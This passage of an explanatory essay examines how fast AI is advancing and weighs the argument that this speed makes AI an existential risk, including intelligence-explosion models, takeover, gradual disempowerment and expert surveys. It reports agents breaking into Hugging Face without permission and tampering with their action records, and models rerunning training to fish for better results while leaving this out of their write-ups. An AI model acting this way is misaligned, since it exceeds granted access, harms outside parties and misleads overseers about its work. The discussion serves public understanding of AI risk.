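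### How fast AI's abilities improve

The most widely quoted measure is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs:

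p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human working time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's figures for the best public models of February and March 2026, which were about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. These figures imply that b is about 2/3. If the same curve held for much longer tasks, the models would complete a 96-hour task about a fifth of the time.

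The horizon measures how hard a task is, and an agent usually finishes a 12-hour task in much less than 12 hours. It also doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of roughly that length the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

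In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. At the second rate, the horizon grows almost sevenfold each year.

METR has since run short of difficult tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and it warns that any time horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. Understanding AI reported a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Cheating makes the measurements even less reliable. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate.

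The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

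The time horizon is also an uneven measure of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length for most other tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A steady doubling of the horizon need not mean steady progress in ability. Other scores have the same weakness. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on an index that combines many tests, above an earlier trend. This is good evidence that the model is better than its predecessors, but "twice as able" has no obvious meaning on such a scale.

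#### Slower progress on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, a computer can check the answers, and the people METR times know as little about the project as a new employee would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked instead at work that the company's own researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human help:

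| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents were improving quickly, but in October they still failed more than half of the tasks in the shorter band, while the best models' 50% horizon in METR's tests was far above four hours. Results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

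The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap discredits the well-known charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extends METR's trend with another index and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data, which would then be about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when he compares the same models. Naam is right that people should not read benchmark horizons as forecasts of unaided office work. The size of his gap is much less certain, because 26.7 hours is an extrapolation into the range where METR doesn't trust its own measurements. OpenAI's staff may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

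METR's update in November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports on one task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Progress on such tasks lags partly because developers can train a model by trial and error far more easily when a computer can check each answer, as it can in coding and mathematics.

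AI's abilities are improving very fast on tasks that a computer can check, and fast but from a lower level on messier work. It is hard to say whether this is unprecedented, because there is no time-horizon series for earlier technologies such as steam engines or mainframes. METR's series starts with models from 2019, so it can support a claim that progress sped up after 2023, but not the claim in Schwab's 2016 book about the years before it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considers whether AI is now also speeding up AI research itself.

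### How fast computing capacity grows

Chips are easier to count than abilities. The research group Epoch AI estimates from sales that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is the nine-month doubling in the table above and in the title of Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 growth was about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after ChatGPT's success. Sales are still growing exponentially, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

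Other estimates give different rates because they measure different things. Epoch AI calculates that the world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on more than a chip's raw calculating speed. Epoch AI also tracks the computing used to train the leading language models.

| Quantity | Growth | Period |
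|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold a year | Since 2024 |
| Total stock of AI computing power | 3-fold | 2025 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | One year, published November 2026 |
| Computing used to train leading language models | About 5-fold a year | Since 2020 |

Annual sales of computing power and the total stock are easy to confuse, but they can grow at different rates for years. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and buys 200 more in a year, tripling the stock to 300. If sales grow 2.5-fold the next year, to 500, the stock reaches 800, about 2.7 times as large. Readers therefore need to know whether a headline about "AI compute" describes sales or stock before they can interpret it.

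This is the strongest evidence for Schwab's claim, at least for recent years. The number of transistors on a chip historically doubled about every two years, far more slowly than every nine months. The comparison is a little unfair, because Epoch AI counts both better chips and more of them, while the older trend describes a single chip. Prices are a fairer test, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. However, computing power is an input to AI, and, as Jones's example of desktop computers showed, a vast increase in it can produce a much smaller increase in what people get done.

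### How fast people and firms adopt AI

The standard study of how long technologies take to spread is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. It followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated how long after its invention each one arrived in each country. The average lag was 45 years. Newer technologies arrived sooner, with lags of more than a century for steamships but less than ten years for the internet.

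AI's lag depends on the starting date. AI took longer than the average technology if we count from the first neural networks in the 1950s. If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it reached much of the world within months and had almost a billion users by February 2026. The internet took until about 2005 to reach a billion users, more than a decade after the first websites. AI had a big advantage because its users already had phones and internet connections, whereas a household that wanted electricity in 1900 had to wait for somebody to lay a cable.

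Trying a tool is also much easier than reorganising work around it. The first factories with dynamos would count as having adopted electricity years before they gained much from it. Comin and another economist, Martí Mestieri, later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how heavily they used them. A single adoption date would not show that widening gap in use.

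The same gap exists within AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints, papers that authors post before formal review, acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use. At the other extreme, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. These researchers work at the company that makes the tools, so they are a poor guide to how soon a hospital or a building firm will follow.

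Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, which is better evidence of changed habits than a count of people who have tried it once. But someone can use a chatbot every day, for recipes for example, without working any differently. Schwab's claim is probably true of first use, since no earlier general-purpose technology seems to have gained a billion users so quickly. It remains unproven for reorganised work, where AI would have to take less than the thirty years that electricity took.

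### How fast institutions respond

The pacing problem, which worried British ministers in 2019, arises partly because lawmaking has many steps. Lawmakers have to notice a problem, agree on its cause, draft rules, negotiate them and give people time to comply. Regulators then have to hire staff who understand the subject. Developers can release several models in that time without asking anyone's permission.

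The European Union's AI Act is a good example because its dates are clear.

| Date | The AI Act | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | GPT-3, from 2020, is the best-known language model |
| December 2022 | National governments agree on their position | ChatGPT is six days old |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | GPT-4 has been out for three months |
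| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | Google launches Gemini the same week |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, follows in September |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | GPT-5 comes out five days later |

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as choosing job applicants. That suited narrow software but not a chatbot that can write a poem, a contract or a computer program. Lawmakers had begun to discuss general-purpose models before ChatGPT, and its success made those models central to the negotiations. The rules for them began to apply four years and three months after the original proposal. On METR's long-run trend, the time horizon would double eight times in that time, or grow about 250-fold.

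The Union was fairly quick by the usual standards of lawmaking. Its data protection law, the GDPR, took more than six years from proposal to application. Britain set up its factory inspectorate 62 years after its first water-powered cotton mill, which dates from 1771. Lawmakers have not become slower, so if the gap between technology and law is now wider than ever, it is because AI is changing faster. But passing a law is only part of the response. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

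Faster lawmaking would not solve a related problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people, businesses and whole cities depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Even a parliament that could pass laws overnight would have regulated dust, because the commission had not foreseen the more serious harms.

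The AI Act's first draft had part of the same problem. In 2021 Europe could have regulated general-purpose models before many businesses relied on them, but few lawmakers knew how much these models would matter. Collingridge's advice was to expect mistakes and choose technologies and policies that are easy to correct. The AI Act partly follows this advice by letting the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses without a new law. Correcting the technology is harder. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but once it has published a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies.

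## The argument that speed makes AI an existential risk

Being unable to recall a published model matters little if the model can't do serious harm. People who think that AI's speed endangers humanity worry about a mistake that would be just as hard to undo but would affect everyone.

### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or to reduce its potential permanently and drastically. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Both philosophers use the loss of humanity's future potential as the criterion, rather than the number of deaths.

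A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, roughly ten times as many as the Second World War. It would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. The Black Death killed at least a quarter of Europe's people within a few years, and the population recovered in about two centuries. The pandemic would become existential only if it led to something worse, such as a war the survivors could not recover from.

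A world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, even if it never killed anyone. Every tyranny so far has ended or could still end, because rulers die, rival countries invade and soldiers refuse orders. A world government would have no rival countries, and one with AI soldiers would need much less obedience from people. Nobody could be certain at the outset that such a regime would last for ever, so calling it an existential risk means claiming that it could not end in any of the usual ways.

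Applying the definition also requires a view of what humanity's potential is. If people lived comfortably while machines made all the important decisions, someone who values self-government might call that an existential catastrophe, but Makridakis thought such a world might not be bad.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from speed goes roughly like this:

1. AI progress will stay very fast or accelerate.
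2. Safety research and institutions adapt more slowly.
3. Systems able to cause global harm will therefore be in use before people can control them.
4. Some of that harm would be irreversible.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version of the argument that speed makes AI an existential risk. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, several economists and philosophers, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research. They say that automating this research could trigger an intelligence explosion, but don't claim that it will.

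The "therefore" in the third premise is weaker than it looks, because safety work can be slower than AI development and still finish in time if it starts early enough or has less to do. The argument also needs all its premises to be true. For illustration, if someone gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance that all of them were true would be 24%. A person could therefore find every premise likely, doubt the conclusion and still think the risk serious.

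### Good, Chalmers and the idea of an explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could beat any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the reasoning more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). If people build AI as intelligent as themselves, they or that AI will build somewhat more intelligent AI, and repeating the process will lead to vastly more intelligent AI, unless something such as a war or a deliberate decision prevents it. The argument requires that a more intelligent designer can make a proportionately larger improvement. If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers,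 but its successor is only 5% better than it, the next 2.5% better, and so on, the series levels off about 21% above the human level. Neither Good nor Chalmers had data on which pattern AI would follow.

Economists have since replaced "intelligence" with something easier to measure, the quality of AI software. If better software halves the computing needed for a task, the same chips can do twice as much work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, that would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

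The model's central quantity is r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI already does all the research, so that doubling software quality also doubles the workforce. Suppose also that each doubling makes the next improvement twice as hard to find.

- If r is 1.2, the doubled workforce speeds research up by 2^1.2, or about 2.3 times. The harder problems halve that, so progress is 1.15 times as fast as before. The next doubling speeds it up again.
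- If r is 0.8, the doubled workforce speeds research up by 2^0.8, or about 1.74 times. After halving, progress is only 0.87 times as fast as before, and it goes on slowing down.

Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, the two cases diverge like this:

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings, about a 1,000-fold improvement |
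|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.3 months | 26 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 15.7 months | 91 months |

In this example, progress with r below 1 still produces a thousandfold improvement in under eight years, although people often say that it "fizzles out" in that case. The threshold therefore matters less for safety than the debate about it suggests.

### Estimates of r

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They guessed that full automation would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32. They thought it about 60% likely that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would fit in more than ten. Their range for r allows for both a rapid explosion and a steady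 slowdown, so these percentages depend heavily on judgement.

Chan and colleagues rely on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI research. The 90% intervals were about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above 1. Using averages of the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

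One input to that calculation, that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast, is hard to believe. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that the standard growth model allows at most a doubling of speed, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. That correction is modest, but the estimate of r could also be wrong. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so r may be too high if some of the gains attributed to researchers came from bigger computers. But the data also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make r too low.

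### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad is the best-known academic critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the idea is an extraordinary claim with too little evidence behind it, and that several ordinary obstacles make such an explosion unlikely.

One sceptic objects that good ideas get harder to find. He points to computer chips, where doubling the number of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This shows that returns diminish, but the model already allows for that, and what matters is how quickly they do. An 18-fold increase in effort is just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly twenty times in the same period. So r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort, was more than four for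 chips. This figure overstates what researchers alone achieved, because the underlying study measures effort by spending, which also bought better machines. Even so, chips are a poor example for his argument.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a million sharing the same computers might achieve little more than a thousand would. Chan and colleagues concede that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they do not know whether experiments have to grow that way. Data may also run short, because the amount of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain the current pace after 2028.

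Time is another bottleneck, because a large training run can take three months or more. In the table's first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 35 months. Ord shows that this cannot happen if each generation of AI takes some fixed minimum time to build, however large each improvement is. He does not think anyone in the field expects literally infinite progress, and his result still allows a very sharp rise. If three successive generations took three months each and were 2, 4 and 16 times better than their predecessors, AI would be 128 times better after nine months.

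Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing have often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess. The recent models do not really answer this. Ord observes that they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Twenty million competent researchers might never produce the idea that one brilliant researcher would have had, though they might not need it if competent work is enough to make AI much better.

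If software progress stalled, the feedback could continue in other ways. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe AI that also improves chip technology, and eventually AI and robots that run all of chip production. These explosions would start more gradually and would probably spread power among more countries and companies than a software explosion, which could happen inside one firm.

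Thorstad's objections seem strong enough to make an intelligence explosion uncertain. They weaken the first premise much less, because it is only that progress will stay very fast or accelerate. METR's time horizon is already growing very fast.

### How much AI research AI can do

AI now does a lot of the work of building AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few per cent of approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though, because a researcher may get ten times as much code and learn only slightly more.

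METR tried to measure AI's effect on progress at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. Mowshowitz says that a "naive" extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

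Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A twofold speed-up is also weak evidence about r. Partial automation could double the pace once and not raise it further, which would matter to Anthropic's competitors but would not be an explosion.

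By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, states that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although some parts are becoming automated while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind has warning thresholds for AI that automates or speeds up AI research. FutureSearch notes that the company listed both as not reached, and estimates a roughly 30% chance that it will report crossing such a threshold by late 2027.

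A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs by itself, and that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

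Both statements could be true, because AI can do much of the work behind a new model while the pace of improvement stays on its old trend, for example if people spend the time they save on less useful tasks. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of acceleration, since they were versions of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth. The safety report deserves more weight than the executive's interview remark because it examines the question directly, but it covers only the period up to October.

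In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI tested a narrower question, whether AI can invent a useful new training method. They chose a recent human invention, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and gave the same problem to two models that had not seen the human method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training, and apparently did so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

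Two newer models did better, but the human method was probably in their training data. They still fell short of it, which suggests that carrying out an idea is difficult, as well as coming up with one. The test used only one problem, and a different problem might have produced a different ranking.

Engineering seems to be less of an obstacle than judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI is greatly speeding up parts of AI research, perhaps doubling the overall pace at one company, but it cannot yet replace the people who decide what to try. Those who expect an explosion have to predict that it soon will. That prediction is reasonable given how quickly AI has gained other abilities, but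 it could be wrong.

### Whether safety research could keep up

Even an intelligence explosion would be less alarming if safety research sped up as much as everything else. Suppose that dangerous AI is five years away and a reliable way to control it is three years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the control method will be ready in about four months, before dangerous AI arrives in six. But if AI speeds up only the research that leads to dangerous AI, that AI will still arrive in six months, while the control method will remain three years away.

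The hopeful version has some support. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. Cybersecurity defences might also improve as quickly as attacks.

However, AI has improved more slowly on work that is hard to check, which includes many safety questions. It is much easier to check whether code runs faster than whether a system will stay honest once it is cleverer than we are. In METR's November tests, models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. That is only one test, but work on controlling AI requires a lot of similar judgement. AI could therefore speed up the development of more capable systems before it speeds up research into controlling them.

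Some defences also need physical work. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public, but American regulators did not authorise it until eleven months later, after trials that needed tens of thousands of volunteers. Faster design would have saved at most two days. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

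Institutions also face the pacing problem. Ord adds that faster progress would mean bigger jumps between models, so society might never get to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. The second premise is probably right overall, though governments could weaken it by preparing emergency powers and safety tests in advance.

### Whether dangerous systems would be in use too early

Current models give some reason to worry about control. In their Epoch AI test, Owen and Bye found that both models, Fable 5 and Sol, reran almost identical training runs until chance made the results look better. Fable 5's working described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion.

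Chan and colleagues describe a more serious incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

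Neither case involved a plan to harm humanity, and people found out about both. The cases show that developers can't yet rely on their models to stay within the limits set for them, but not that more capable models would seek power or be able to keep it, as the worst scenarios require.

Sceptics reply that being able to build a system is different from putting it in charge of something. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow spread of AI protects people, because a hospital or bank that finds a system unreliable can restrict it or go back to the old one.

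This argument works well for hospitals but less well for AI companies, which use their newest models internally before releasing them. The hacking agents had no customers and no approval from any hospital or bank, yet they still broke into another company. If AI ends up doing most AI research, the most important systems will operate inside a few companies, where outside checks are weakest, and competition may lead even careful companies to shorten their own checks. Chan and colleagues worry that people would also lose the chance and the expertise to spot problems, and that a system with bad aims could pass those aims on to its successors.

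The sceptics are therefore right that the third premise doesn't follow from fast progress alone. It also depends on developers using powerful systems before they understand them. Developers have already done this on a small scale, and stricter testing could make it less likely.

### Whether humanity could recover

The premise about irreversible harm gets the least attention, even though without it the argument would be about catastrophic rather than existential risk. Most disasters leave survivors, and an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would have to find people on every continent, on remote islands and in submarines.

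In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate overheating of the planet. They concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but that they could not rule it out. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, be able to deceive people, and be able to keep running without human maintenance.

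That last requirement rules out the AI of 2026, which depends on people to run power stations and replace broken chips, but not an AI with a large stock of capable robots. The loss could also be permanent without anybody dying, if AI systems controlled enough of the world's weapons and industry to defeat any attempt to remove them. A small group of people with such systems could hold power in the same way, which would be the world tyranny described above.

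It is very hard to estimate how likely an irreversible outcome is, though one is easy to describe. An ordinary disaster prompts people to change course, so the crucial question is whether they could still do so after one caused by AI.

### Slow disasters and fast successes

People could also lose control without a sudden jump in AI capability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and culture serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. A government that relies on taxes from workers has to keep those workers reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI does the work and provides the tax revenue, that pressure weakens, as it does in some countries that rely on oil revenue. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and governments that have grown dependent on AI companies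 find them harder to regulate. After enough sensible decisions to save money, people might no longer be able to regain control.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

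Critics can fairly say that slow change leaves time for elections, strikes and new laws, and that the owners of AI companies are also human. Many workers displaced by earlier machines kept the vote. But they could still find other work that employers needed, and these writers think AI could end that. Their case is less developed than the one for a sudden takeover, and nobody knows when the loss would become irreversible, but it is enough to show that slow progress is not automatically safe.

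Speed alone is also not enough to cause a disaster. Ten years of AI progress in a single year might cause no lasting harm if the right safeguards were in place. Developers would keep each new system on computers with no connection to the outside world, have reliable ways to find hidden aims, and release a system only after independent testers had tried to make it misbehave. Some of the most capable systems would work on defences, and governments would have agreed in advance who could order a pause. Nobody has yet shown how to do several of these things, particularly finding hidden aims, but fast progress does not by itself make any of them impossible.

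Speed is therefore better understood as making other dangers worse. It leaves less time to find mistakes and gives whoever is ahead a larger lead. Slowing AI down would help only if people used the extra time to improve control or protect their own influence.

### What experts think the risk is

Experts give very different estimates of the risk, and the main surveys are fairly old for this subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though the question didn't ask how likely a catastrophe was. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. The least concerned respondents tended to know the least about such ideas, perhaps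 because knowing the arguments makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to read them.

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences took part, about 15% of those invited. Different groups of them answered different versions of the question about human extinction:

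| Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first event, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

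In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to try to get better answers through debate. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes how 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events, debated for months and earned rewards for persuasive reasoning.

| By 2100 | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
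|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters and the AI specialists both thought a catastrophe at least four times as likely as extinction, so the two figures are not interchangeable. After months of argument, the groups still mostly disagreed with each other. The superforecasters had the better record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Some of the AI specialists may have chosen the subject because they were already more worried about it.

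These surveys can show that concern about extinction is common, though far from universal, among people who build AI. They can't show whether the true risk is nearer 0.4% or 10%. The respondents answered before AI agents could do several hours of a programmer's work or break into another company, and a new survey could produce higher or lower estimates.

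## Which benefits are expected, and how they are weighed against existential risk

Whether people should accept even a 0.4% chance of human extinction from AI depends on how large the benefits are, who gets them and whether there is a safer way to get them. The promised benefits fall roughly into three groups: higher income, better health and science, and progress on goals that countries share.

### What AI has delivered so far

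Higher income would come mainly from productivity growth, and forecasts of that growth range from almost none to explosive. AI has had little effect on workers' pay so far. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay. People who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, but up to 2024 their earnings and hours had not measurably changed. The tools have become much better since then, and shareholders could gain long before employees do.

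The evidence on health is stronger. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In 2025 the researchers reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have become dangerous. Follow-up results in 2026 showed slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance.

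A drug for a lung-scarring disease is a useful early test of AI's benefits to science, because AI helped choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The groups were too small to establish whether the drug works.

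The shared goals are usually the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a list of 17 goals and 169 narrower targets for 2030, on matters such as poverty, schooling and clean water. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues (2020) asked experts from several fields to look for published evidence on each target. They concluded that AI could help with 134 targets and hinder 59. These add up to 193, so AI could do both for at least 24 targets. For example, it can help run an electricity grid efficiently, but its data centres use a lot of electricity.

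The exercise predates ChatGPT and is now dated. It counted AI's possible effects, and gave a small effect on one target the same weight as a huge effect on another. Velarde drew on a similar source, a 2019 summit on AI for good, where experts saw an opportunity to reach the goals if projects were well defined and addressed real problems.

A 2025 World Bank study measured the effects of one such project, in which secondary school pupils in Nigeria attended after-school English sessions with a chatbot and a teacher for six weeks. They then scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test than other pupils, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. That is a large effect for six weeks, but the other pupils got no extra lessons, so some of it may have come from the additional teaching rather than the chatbot.

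### Rich and poor countries

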